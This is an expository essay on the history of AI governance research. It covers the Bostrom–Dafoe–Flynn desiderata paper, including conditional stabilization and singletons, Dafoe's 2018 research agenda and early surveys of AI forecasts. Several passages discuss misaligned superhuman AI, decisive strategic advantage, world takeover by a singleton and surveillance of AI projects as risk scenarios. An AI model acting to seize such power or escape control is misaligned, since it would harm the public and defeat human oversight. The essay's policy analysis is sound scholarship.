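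Epsilon-magnanimity is the idea that in a rich enough world, a tiny amount of generosity can do a great deal of good. The paper's example is a basic income. The name comes from epsilon, the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

Paying $40,000 a year to 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings (a factor of 64).

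Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines reach human-level intelligence. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. The calculation holds the human population constant and covers only the income, although in the paper the same 5% would also pay for "futuristic-quality healthcare".

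At that level of wealth, whether a rich state gives away 0.1% of its output or 10% may matter much less than whether it gives anything at all. The paper also applies this to factory farming. A planner who cares slightly about animals will allow it while other ways of producing meat are expensive but discourage it once society is rich enough, whereas a planner who does not care at all will never discourage it. The aim is therefore to keep generosity above zero. A footnote suggests either letting many actors with different values each have some influence or ensuring that at least one extremely powerful actor is a little generous. The first approach suits a multipolar world, while the second would work under a singleton, provided that the singleton turned out well.

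### Population

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used "mind crime" to mean computation that is wrong in itself, for example because it creates a sentient mind and mistreats it. The policy paper gives four reasons why people might commit this wrong without noticing. Digital minds are new, and lawmakers are not used to considering their welfare. They can be invisible, running inside a processor with no face or voice to arouse sympathy. It may be unclear what counts as mistreating them. And they may be so cheap to make that a great deal of suffering could happen quickly. Machine-learning researchers already create large numbers of partly trained agents, and according to the paper, nobody knows how sophisticated such agents can become before some of them can feel.

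The paper's discussion of population policy starts from how quickly digital minds could be copied. In many rich countries, parents may have as many children as they like, and the state supports children whose parents cannot. That system would collapse if a parent could make a million children in an afternoon. Without limits on copying, competition could push incomes down to subsistence level. One remedy in the paper is to require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live decently.

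Voting raises a similar difficulty, because if digital minds have equal votes, a faction can win elections by copying itself. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let people in effect buy votes by paying for copies. One way to do the first is to make votes hereditary, so that anyone who creates a new voter must split their own vote with it.

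Both desiderata seem to require a lot of coordination. A country that limited copying would fall behind one that did not. According to the paper, only global coordination would keep incomes from falling to subsistence level in Hanson's model of an economy of digital minds.

### Process

The last three desiderata concern how people make decisions. The paper describes wisdom as reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right, which includes being able to abandon a badly mistaken plan. It also calls for decision-makers who understand the technology well enough to choose and follow expert advice. It leaves open whether they should be one person or many, and whether authority should be central or dispersed.

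Under "speed and decisiveness", the paper calls for the ability to change constitutions quickly and to "decide and impose global governance arrangements" much faster than states negotiate treaties. In brackets, it gives the alternative of being able to slow AI development so that slower institutions can keep up.

The paper calls for adaptability because AI could weaken principles people now take for granted. For example, if an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable, and the law might require each person to have an AI adviser. The other main example is political participation, which people value for its own sake and because it brings information into decisions and makes different interests count. A superintelligence that already knew what everyone wanted could weaken the last two reasons. The paper doesn't say that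 voting should end, but its argument leaves intrinsic value as the main reason for participation.

### Conditional stabilization

Most of what remains of the singleton idea in the paper is in the desideratum of conditional stabilization. It holds that if global coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically, someone should take the necessary drastic measures in time. The authors say this might require "a feasible option (for some actor or actors) to establish a singleton", or instead intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

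The claim is more modest than the one in the 2005 note. A singleton is now one of three possible remedies, and only for an emergency. The other two could be narrower. An agency that only monitored laboratories for one kind of weapon, for example, would not be a singleton.

The text then suggests that the world might acquire such an option by improving existing international institutions and strengthening norms of cooperation. In a footnote, it recommends more research on global governance and on "possibilities for world government", and suggests that governments solve current coordination problems partly for practice. But the text also considers preferring paths that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which the actor could use to stabilize the world if necessary.

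The condition restricts using the power but not having it. An actor cannot improvise the means to stop every dangerous project on Earth after the danger appears, so the means must exist beforehand, even if nobody ever needs them. The paper does not specify who decides whether the condition holds. A government with a decisive advantage would likely judge its own case, and it would have an interest in finding that the emergency had arrived.

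This is hard to reconcile with continuity. A decisive strategic advantage and automated surveillance appear under allocation as possible causes of extreme concentration, but under efficiency as possible safeguards. One possible answer is that desiderata are meant to be traded off, and that continuity counts only against unnecessary concentration. That makes the two compatible in principle, but doesn't help in deciding how much concentration is necessary.

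The wish for widely spread power is easier to reconcile with a singleton, because the paper defines such power in terms of individuals. A world government could leave people in control of their own lives and protect them with inalienable rights, but countries that value their sovereignty would lose it even if their citizens kept every personal freedom.

The principle that some actor should be able to stabilize the world passes the universalizability test because it does not name the actor. But a government that adopted it could easily conclude that each power should try to become that actor, which fails the test because it is advice to race. Work on treaties or shared monitoring avoids this problem because several powers can pursue it together.

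It is also not obvious that surveillance would work. A commenter on the online notes argues that a law enforcement agency could hardly tell a dangerous AI project from a safe one. An inspector with a checklist would see a robot that puts strawberries on plates and have no way of knowing what its design could do with a different goal. The threat of prison would also do little to deter people who expected their project to bring either utopia or the end of the world within five years.

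It is unclear how much these passages changed between 2016 and 2018. The online notes list no change to conditional stabilization, but their author did not compare the versions section by section. At least one reference is new, because the 2018 text cites Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" to explain stabilization, and he was still preparing that paper in 2018. It is about technologies that could make it easy to devastate civilisation.

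### Would an opponent of any singleton agree?

Bostrom and colleagues say they try to be "somewhat neutral" between many common views and the interests of influential actors. Conditional stabilization is a good test of this, since many people reject world government in any form.

Some of them can accept the direction of change and still be opposed. For example, someone might rate the existence of an option to form a singleton at −8 today, on a scale where 0 is indifference, and at −5 if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. That person is still against the option but has moved in the direction the paper predicts, which is all the vector field method requires.

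Other opponents, such as those who hold that no one may rule the world whatever the consequences, would not change their minds after learning about doomsday devices. The authors can treat this view as a rare exception because they claim to address only a wide range of views, not all of them.

Opponents who accept the paper's facts but draw the opposite conclusion are harder to dismiss. If AI lets a regime survive without the support of its people, a bad singleton would be harder to remove in the age of superintelligence than today. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more than a failure of coordination could therefore conclude that the special circumstances make a singleton less acceptable. Whether those circumstances strengthen or weaken the case for a singleton depends on the relative size of the two risks, and the paper doesn't estimate either one.

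The republican political theory associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a more principled reason to refuse. On this view, a person is free only if nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody ever does. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this to a superintelligent AI with limited authority over human beings, and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate them if they could not effectively contest its decisions. The same reasoning counts against a human government with a decisive advantage, even one that holds its power in reserve for an emergency, because the objection is to the power itself.

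A republican could still accept a monitoring agency if the people under it shared control over it and could challenge its actions. So conditional stabilization is neutral in its aim, since almost anyone can agree that preventing a catastrophic failure of coordination matters more when such failures become more likely. The means the paper suggests are harder to defend as neutral, especially where one actor would hold the power alone.

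Continuity similarly favours those who already have something to lose. The authors admit that if people swapped places at random, those who are badly off today would gain on average at the expense of the elite. They reply that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds would rather reduce inequality than exchange a few rich people for a few poor ones. This is a fair reply to an egalitarian philosopher, but it gives a poor person no selfish reason to prefer continuity, and the paper counts selfish reasons elsewhere.

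### Responses to the paper

Rost calls the paper the closest earlier work to his own, but says it does not set out necessary conditions or classify the ways a proposal can fail. He proposes six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and treats a proposal that fails any one of them as inadequate. With desiderata, a plan that does badly on one can make up for it on others. That suits an early list of considerations, but it also means a large enough gain in safety could outweigh almost any loss of liberty. Rost's stricter rule avoids this, but he concedes that existing institutions such as central banks do not fully meet all six requirements either.

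The philosopher John Symons reviewed Liao's collection in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He calls the chapter "fascinating" but suggests that parts of it depend on unrealistically optimistic predictions about timing. He reads superintelligence as a kind of philosophical fable, like the "state of nature" that early modern thinkers used to reason about government. Vast wealth from AI would change what rich countries owe to poor ones, but so does ordinary economic growth. Symons thinks the questions remain even if superintelligence never comes. This fits the authors' invitation to read the paper as an exercise, but it makes the circumstances they treat as special seem more ordinary.

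The writer of the online notes was more sympathetic but reached a related view. He found the paper reasonable and free of large leaps, and thought the sections on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. His main reservation was about conditional stabilization. He wrote that global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and wondered whether it was premature to go straight to it when there might be finer distinctions between kinds of surveillance.

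There is little sign that the paper changed any particular policy. For the 2021 national assessment of British research, the University of Oxford submitted a case study of FHI's influence on AI policy and listed the chapter among six works behind it. The case study attributes specific effects, such as recommendations by parliamentary committees, to testimony by FHI staff and to other publications.

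The authors did not expect their list of desiderata to influence policy directly. They said that it was incomplete and that turning it into concrete proposals would take further research. They also expected those proposals to differ between actors, because a company and a state have different powers and face different political constraints.

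## The 2018 research agenda

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left it to later research to turn their desiderata into proposals. While they were still revising their paper, Dafoe was writing a guide to the research, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018). He finished a first draft in July 2017 and issued version 1.0 on 27 August 2018 as director of the new Centre for the Governance of AI. The 53-page agenda consists largely of questions.

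Dafoe wrote the agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. He warns them that the agenda is "long and dense", that parts of it go beyond his expertise, and that it doesn't include advice on which question to pick. He concentrates on extreme risks without claiming that they are likely. He says that risks are often more urgent to anticipate than benefits, and that markets are less likely to address the risks.

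### The talks of 2017

Dafoe had studied the causes of war before he turned to AI. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on Trying to Prepare the World* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalled telling friends not to worry about AI yet, because machines still lost to people at the board game Go. He had planned to wait for tenure before working on AI, but after DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength in 2016, he contacted Bostrom.

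At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe used deaths in war to explain why people should study a danger that may never occur. Small wars are the most common, but the two world wars caused most of the deaths. When he extended the pattern to wars larger than any so far, most of the expected harm came from those that would kill a billion people or more. He then calculated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, each for a century, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. He told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously.

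The weakness of this argument is that it rests entirely on the extrapolation, since nobody has data on such wars. A questioner at Yale had raised the same problem with Dafoe about AI, asking, "How will you be empirical about this?" He answered that it was hard to get data on the future, "but we try".

In Boston, Dafoe also relayed a conjecture that making an advanced AI system do what its builders want may be fairly easy if they have time to test the finished product, and almost impossible if they don't. If so, safety depends on whether the builders have the time and the incentive to test, which is a question for social scientists. Dafoe ruled out stopping AI altogether as politically infeasible.

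The agenda's plan was in place by the end of the year. Dafoe's slides for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, already divided the subject into the same three groups of questions. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford that January, defined the problem in the words he would use in August. Two projects on the slides were close to Bostrom's concerns. The first, "unipolar versus multipolar outcomes", has no section of its own in the agenda. The second was about what to do if somebody made a breakthrough to general AI tomorrow, and a very similar scenario opens the agenda.

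### The problem and the scenario

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as how to devise global norms, policies and institutions that give people the best chance of developing and using advanced AI well. By advanced AI he means systems much more capable than those of 2018. AI safety deals with how to build such systems, while governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. Those people need suitable goals and incentives, time, training and a supportive organisation.

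Dafoe's central concept is transformative AI, meaning AI that could cause radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Other writers had used the term for anything from the reorganisation of an industry to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and he deliberately chose a definition in between. The first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people, so researchers who looked only for revolutions might miss their beginnings. He admits that the wider concept could distract researchers from the largest effects.

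Superintelligence still appears in the agenda, but as a "more long-term and abstract perspective". This makes the subject easier to approach than in the desiderata paper, where readers had to assume machines that could replace almost all human labour. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe argued that extreme risks would remain even if AI algorithms never improved again. With more data, sensors and computing power, the AI of 2017 could put masses of people out of work or let a state watch everybody. It could also find the missile submarines that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack, which would make a first strike more tempting.

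Dafoe illustrates the problem by imagining a leading AI lab a year in the future. The lab concludes that a major effort could produce superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in strategically important areas, such as hacking, lie detection, persuasion or perhaps AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first, how several modest ones might combine, or how hard it will be to make them safe. The governance problem is to have advice ready for the lab, governments and the public on how to handle that situation and AI's other high-stakes effects.

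Much of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book was about whether a lab in this position would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dafoe asks what plans and organisations should already exist when the lab gets there. The scenario is optimistic in that the lab has a year or two of warning. AlphaGo, by contrast, surprised the world, partly because outsiders didn't know how much talent and money DeepMind had put into Go.

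### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe begins his list of catastrophic risks with robust totalitarianism. AI could help a regime detect lies, manipulate people and track them through their digital traces. Autonomous weapons would also remove a check on dictators, who have always needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Bostrom feared a world government that nobody could overthrow, whereas the totalitarianism Dafoe describes can arise in one country at a time, including in a current democracy.

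The next risk in the agenda is war between great powers. A state may attack early if it expects AI to give its rival the ability to launch a crushing first strike, or even just to shift the balance of power. AI could also cause a war that neither side intended by speeding up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.

Another risk is misaligned AI, meaning broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values. Such systems could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely if labs or countries are racing, and he cites the 2013 race model.

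Even a world that avoided all of this could suffer value erosion from competition. Actors repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what would keep them competitive, and those who choose what they care about lose wealth and power. Cutting corners on safety is one example of this process. Bostrom had made a similar argument about evolution in the singleton note. In a later handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), Dafoe cites a 2004 work by Bostrom for the idea and suggests that economic competition may already be eroding privacy, equality and sustainability.

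Value erosion is also the risk closest to Dafoe's earlier academic work on whether people control technology at all. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". One of his case studies was Japan, whose rulers kept most of the world out until an American fleet arrived and demanded trade. The example shows why one country's refusal may not last, but it doesn't show that an agreement among all the main competitors would fail.

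Dafoe describes all four risks as negative externalities, an economist's term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Pollution is the usual example, and people don't generally think that controlling it requires a singleton. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said that local authorities should decide how to handle local harms, because different places can then try different rules and see which work. This keeps the variety Bostrom feared a singleton would lose. But Dafoe thinks most of AI's externalities cross borders, so countries have to agree on a policy and can't experiment in the same way.

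He makes a much stronger claim in the agenda, that the right institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. He doesn't argue for it at any length, and it is doubtful for misaligned AI. Good institutions could give developers time to look for a technical solution, but they can't guarantee that one exists.

### The three clusters

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to the work of building a new city.

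| Cluster | In the city | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will progress be sudden and broad, or gradual and uneven? What does safety cost? Can outsiders recognise a safe system? |
| AI politics | Developers, residents and businesses with conflicting aims | Will AI make dictatorships more durable? When would a state take control of AI research? What starts a race? |
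| Ideal governance | A master plan that everybody could support | What do different groups want from AI? Who should decide what, and by what voting rules? |

The technical cluster begins with sudden progress, because there is little point in studying the order in which important abilities arrive if most of them arrive together. Dafoe uses a formula to show one way progress could be sudden. Progress depends on three inputs that cannot replace one another, so it equals the smallest of *X*, *Y* and *Z*. If *Y* and *Z are* already at 1 and *X* is at 0, progress is 0, and a breakthrough that raises *X* to 1 raises progress to 1 at once. The inputs already in place are called an overhang. An example is a large stock of computers that becomes far more useful once somebody finds the right algorithm.

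He gave Wiblin and Harris another reason to expect a jump. Training an AI system then took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer that had just trained its first general AI could therefore use the same computers to run about ten million copies. In the agenda, he cites Bostrom's arguments for expecting rapid, general progress and Hanson's and Christiano's arguments against expecting it, and leaves the question open.

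The singleton hypothesis reappears in this cluster in a new form. Dafoe asks whether each new capability will favour attack or defence, make destruction easy, or give an advantage to whoever has it first. Technology that favours defence makes a multipolar world more stable, while advantages for attackers and first movers make a decisive strategic advantage more likely. These questions are narrower than Bostrom's argument from a long historical trend, and a military analyst could start on some of them right away.

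The politics cluster includes, "potentially most importantly," international security. Dafoe treats races as partly a matter of belief, which the 2013 model could not do because it fixed the level of enmity. He told Wiblin and Harris that if one government thinks another regards AI as a strategic weapon, it has to worry about what the other will do, even if it doesn't share that view. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was commenting on schoolchildren's science projects. He also said that Russia would share its AI because a race would be dangerous, but journalists around the world repeated only the remark about ruling the world.

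Research on ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. It gets four pages of the agenda, compared with 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for politics, and Dafoe calls it the least developed cluster both in his text and in the field. This is a large gap, because he defines the field as devising institutions. In Boston, he had given one reason for the gap, which was that those with the power to enact the best possible proposal might reject it.

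He still thinks the work is worth doing, because rivals are more likely to cooperate if they can picture a future that suits them both. It is also easier to write a principle into an institution while little is at stake. His example is the desiderata paper's idea of agreeing in advance to share the wealth from AI.

### The safety production function

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given set of inputs will yield, such as the steel a mill can make from certain amounts of ore, labour and energy. Dafoe applies the idea to safety, though without writing down an equation. His inputs include money, talent, computing power, time for testing, limits on what the system can do, and norms that encourage staff to report risks. He wants researchers to find out how much safety each input adds, and at what stage of development.

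Opinions about the cost of safety varied widely. On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe by spending an extra 1% to 10% of the system's development cost. On the medium view, the extra cost is perhaps 10% to 100%, and the outcome depends on incentives. Some people who hold this view expect companies to want safe products anyway, or to start wanting them after accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. Others expect the world to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists expect profit, power and overconfidence to outweigh safety, especially if reckless developers have no small accidents to learn from. On the hard view, safety costs more than the system itself, and the task is like landing on the moon without a test launch. Dafoe lists "We don't know" as a separate view.

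The institutions must be stronger the more performance a developer gives up for safety, and the more money or power that performance would have brought. If precautions make a system 10% worse, and each 1% of lost performance reduces revenue by 0.5%, the developer loses about 5% of its revenue. Pressure from customers or a professional norm might then be enough to persuade it to take the precautions. If buyers want only the best system, the developer could lose almost all its revenue.

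No firm will accept a loss like that unless its rivals have to take the same precautions. Somebody must then set a common rule, check that everyone keeps it, and be strong enough to stop those who don't. Dafoe expects that the world won't need "radical institutional innovation" if the trade-off is modest, but he thinks more extreme solutions may be necessary if it is steep or if a small lead in performance is very valuable.

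The timing of safety work matters as well as its total cost. Dafoe's slides distinguish work that can go on alongside development from work that has to wait until the end. If safety adds 20% to the cost but teams can do the work in parallel, a developer with enough staff need not slow down. If the work has to come last, the developer must pause while its rivals catch up, as in Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months to add. It also matters whether others can see that a safe system is safe. In the agenda, Dafoe asks whether engineers could separate a machine's goals from its abilities, so that inspectors could examine the goals without learning the developer's technical secrets.

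The safety production function addresses a gap in the argument for conditional stabilization. Bostrom and colleagues wanted drastic measures only if coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically, but they had no way to estimate how likely that was. Dafoe names some of the quantities needed to estimate this, but nobody had measured them in 2018, and his percentages describe what people believed. He doesn't pursue the awkward implication that a steep trade-off makes strong institutions more necessary but also harder to set up, because every state would give up more by joining.

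### When rivals might cooperate

Dafoe writes that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few states, and ends with permanent institutions. Norms can arise without formal agreement, but they tend to be crude. He offers six conjectures about what would make cooperation on transformative AI more likely, and briefly assesses how AI compares with other fields.

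| Cooperation is more likely if | How AI compares |
|---|---|
| Both sides see great benefit in an agreement and little in acting alone | Better, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Better than in other international arms races |
| They agree on what compliance would mean | Worse |
| Anyone can check compliance easily, openly and fast | Worse, though new techniques might help |
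| Neither side risks much if the other cheats | Worse, though new techniques might help |
| There is otherwise little temptation to cheat | Worse |

The fifth condition depends partly on breakout time, the time a cheater needs to gain a real advantage from a violation. If inspectors take three months to notice the violation, a breakout time of two years leaves the other side 21 months to respond, but with a breakout time of two months the warning comes too late. Sudden progress in AI would shorten breakout time, so answering the first question in the technical cluster would also show how far states could safely trust a treaty.

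Dafoe explained some of the poor scores when he compared AI with nuclear technology for Wiblin and Harris. Nuclear energy was useful, but the world could manage without it, whereas AI may transform every sector of the economy, so the temptation to cheat is much greater. Some steps in producing nuclear fuel are also clear signs of a weapon. An AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one as well, so it is hard to write a rule that forbids only the dangerous task.

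Dafoe's judgement about trust is the least well supported. He bases it on a "relatively cooperative relationship" between China and the West, but elsewhere in the agenda he mentions the American trade war with China and Western complaints that China was extracting technology unfairly. The first condition could change fastest, since it depends on what governments believe. A frightening accident or convincing research could improve the prospects for an agreement without any change in the technology. Dafoe doesn't say how to weight the conditions, so four unfavourable judgements out of six don't show that cooperation will fail.

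### Four models of third-party control

One way out of a race is to give an outside body some authority over the racers. Dafoe describes four models of such a body, each more powerful than the last.

The weakest model is an international agency that sets and administers safety standards. He considers this feasible and almost certainly worth trying, since states can't tell who is complying until they agree on what compliance means. In the next model, the agency also carries out inspections and rules on violations. It has no enforcement power of its own, but after a ruling it authorises states to impose sanctions, much as the World Trade Organization does.

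An agency of the third kind could enforce the rules itself. Dafoe says little about how, but it would have to be strong enough to make a great power back down. The fourth model takes its name from the Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed in 1946. The agency would run AI development itself, largely outside the control of the great powers, and have a monopoly on any AI of military importance.

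The first two models fall far short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since the states keep their armies and can ignore a ruling if they accept the consequences. The other two are harder to classify. An agency with a monopoly on AI would have no formal say over taxes or territory. But if AI did confer a decisive strategic advantage, the agency would have that advantage. It could then become a singleton by accident, because only its constitution and the character of its staff would stop it from taking control of everything else.

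Dafoe says that designers would have to take great care to reassure powerful states and to ensure that the agency was competent and well motivated, especially in the fourth model. He also asks how to build a government that cannot slide into totalitarianism, and whether great powers would ever hand over so much power. As evidence, he cites the failure of the atomic plan and the more successful arms control that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

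### Stabilization and the world hegemon

After the four models, Dafoe describes other ways to escape a race in four sentences. One side might form a coalition that wins or that includes everyone. One or more racers might also carry out "unilateral 'stabilization' of the world, without risking catastrophe". This is the closest he comes to the older idea that a leader could use its advantage to impose order. The qualification about catastrophe matters because a state that saw a rival preparing to stabilize the world alone would have a strong motive for preventive war, which is on his list of dangers.

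Dafoe then promises that the part on ideal governance will discuss the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon". That part never uses the word "hegemon", but it briefly discusses how institutions can resist capture by a tyrant or an oppressive majority. He lists devices that countries already use, including free elections, independent courts, federalism and constitutional rights. He doesn't say how they would work for a world power with no equal.

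Dafoe had been a little more definite in Boston, where he said that whatever organisation develops advanced AI should have a written constitution committing it to the common good, enough transparency for outsiders to check whether it complies, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders. Bostrom's definition of a singleton included none of these requirements. The last is the most important, because permanent misrule was what Bostrom feared most from a singleton, and leaders whom others can remove have a much harder time making their rule permanent. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Dafoe said the fundamental problem of politics is how to build a powerful "leviathan" that doesn't abuse its power. He thought many countries had managed this fairly well, but AI is now giving the leviathan far better tools for surveillance and coercion.

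The agenda's main discussion of stabilization is more cautious than the remark about a hegemon. Dafoe says preventing new extreme risks may require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects by someone who can shut them down. Countries in a multipolar world might achieve this by cooperating, but it may require a concentration of power. He then asks, "What are the least infringing possible stabilization arrangements?"

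That question reverses the order of the argument in Bostrom's note, where he starts with a supreme agency and asks what it could solve. Dafoe starts with one task, preventing world-destroying technology, and looks for the least intrusive way to do it. A standards agency would be enough if safety turned out to be cheap and easy to observe. Otherwise, something like the fourth model might be needed.

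Surveillance may come in less intrusive forms. In principle, cryptographic methods could let an authority search encrypted data for signs of a particular crime without being able to read the rest. This might protect innocent people's privacy, but it would not help an inspector who cannot tell a dangerous AI project from a safe one.

Dafoe sums up the desiderata as two principles in tension, security and autonomy. Security includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, and autonomy includes freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. He states the conflict more openly than the earlier paper did, but leaves it unresolved. His examples of the desiderata omit the two that concern digital minds.

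Bostrom was still asking whether the world can survive without much stronger central power. GovAI's annual report (2018) lists the agenda alongside his manuscript on the vulnerable world hypothesis, in which he argues that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The agenda, written at the same institute in the same year, considers how little central power might be enough.

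### New disciplines and new actors

Continuing the singleton note would have required more philosophy, but Dafoe's agenda requires experts from many fields, whom he lists for each cluster. Research on the technical landscape needs economic modellers, forecasters and historians of technology as well as AI researchers. Research on politics needs specialists in international relations and domestic politics, and research on ideal governance needs scholars of ethics, psychology, culture and religion. Political scientists had long studied how to design constitutions and restrain rulers, so he advises the field to learn from them and recruit them instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

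Dafoe calls a question tractable if a researcher can tackle it on its own with a clear method, or if it comes down to a matter of fact. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he suggested historical studies of scientific collaborations such as CERN and the International Space Station, models of races, and surveys of public opinion. Flynn had described an earlier stage of the work as disentangling, or finding out what the problems are. Dafoe thought disentangling was still the highest priority, but that there were now enough well-defined projects for "normal science" to begin.

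AI scores on the Atari game *Frostbite* improved so slowly between 2013 and mid-2015 that a straight-line projection would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100, but new methods reached that level by the end of 2015. Dafoe therefore wants forecasters to make many explicit predictions about the near future and check which theories predict well. He thinks a good target is one that AI will almost always reach if an important change is close, and almost never reach if it isn't.

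This advice is in tension with his remark in the same interview that the question, not the method, should guide research, just as people should look for their keys where they dropped them and not under the lamp. A field that recruits people to work on tractable questions will tend to neglect harder ones, even when they matter more. Who should hold power if coordination fails is among the least tractable questions in the agenda, and it belongs to the cluster with the fewest pages.

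Dafoe's agenda also considers more kinds of actors. In Bostrom's note the actors are mostly states and hypothetical future powers, and in the race model they are teams that differ only in capability. Dafoe asks how companies would respond if their government tried to close or take over their research, and what part the researchers would play. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the policy specialist Jessica Cussins described how Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract with the American military. Google then published ethical principles and said that it would not renew the contract. The staff of a leading lab can therefore influence what the lab does in a race, which a model with one decision-maker per team cannot represent.

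Dafoe wanted surveys that would show in advance how people might react to a shock from AI like the one Sputnik caused, since publics can act against the wishes of their leaders. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration, which didn't want a space race, tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not very significant. Within months, Dafoe writes, public alarm had reoriented American technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA.

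### The questions in 2025 and 2026

Some of these questions now occupy whole teams. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Dafoe in 2025, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His group was testing the company's largest models for dangerous capabilities, forecasting when others would arrive, and planning how to reduce the risks. It was doing the agenda's measurement and forecasting work inside a company, on real systems. This work had also led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for managing extreme risks from such models. Jade Leung, who had worked closely with Dafoe in Oxford, was by then chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. The institute belongs to one government, so it is at most a national counterpart to the standards agency in Dafoe's first model.

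The theory of races has also advanced. In 2018 Dafoe called it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but he asked whether this was robust and cited an economic model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Later models, including his with Stafford and Trager and the 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, show that a small margin makes a race more dangerous only under some conditions.

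Researchers have also worked on ideal governance, Dafoe's third cluster, though more abstractly. Rost's 2026 paper, for example, sets conditions that a plan must meet but does not propose one.

The field did not permanently adopt the three clusters as its way of classifying research. The 2023 literature review *Advanced AI Governance* instead sorts research by purpose, beginning with work that clarifies the problems and work that identifies options for dealing with them. It also finds that the field still lacks clarity about its own research programmes.

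The agenda called for institutions that would work even if the people in charge turned out to be unwise. Dafoe's view of the most urgent task seems to have since shifted towards the people themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that at turning points in history much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and that he had joined DeepMind partly to advise such people from the inside. He praised the wisdom of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

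## Measuring forecasts, public opinion and China's AI capability

When Dafoe published his agenda in August 2018, the Oxford group already had some data. A survey of machine-learning researchers had appeared the year before, and a report on China's AI in March. YouGov had polled 2,000 Americans in June for a study published in January 2019. These studies addressed matters that Bostrom's singleton note had left open. He gave no date for the technology that might produce a singleton, didn't ask whether the people living under one would agree to it, and didn't say who was best placed to take the lead.

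### When researchers expected human-level AI

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent four groups of experts a short questionnaire about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts saw a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and they expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

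In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) thanked Bostrom for inspiring their work but set a harder test for "high-level machine intelligence", which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied.

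Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for instance the years by which they thought the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45 years, in 2061.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. But the average forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years. Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked to name the year in which the chance would reach a given level than when asked to give the chance for a given year. Nobody knew which wording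 produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts rested mainly on technical knowledge, one would expect eminence to matter more than where someone went to university.

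The people who replied were slightly junior to those who didn't, with an average of 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and fewer citations. This probably had little effect on the results, since neither measure predicted the dates people gave, but people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to answer.

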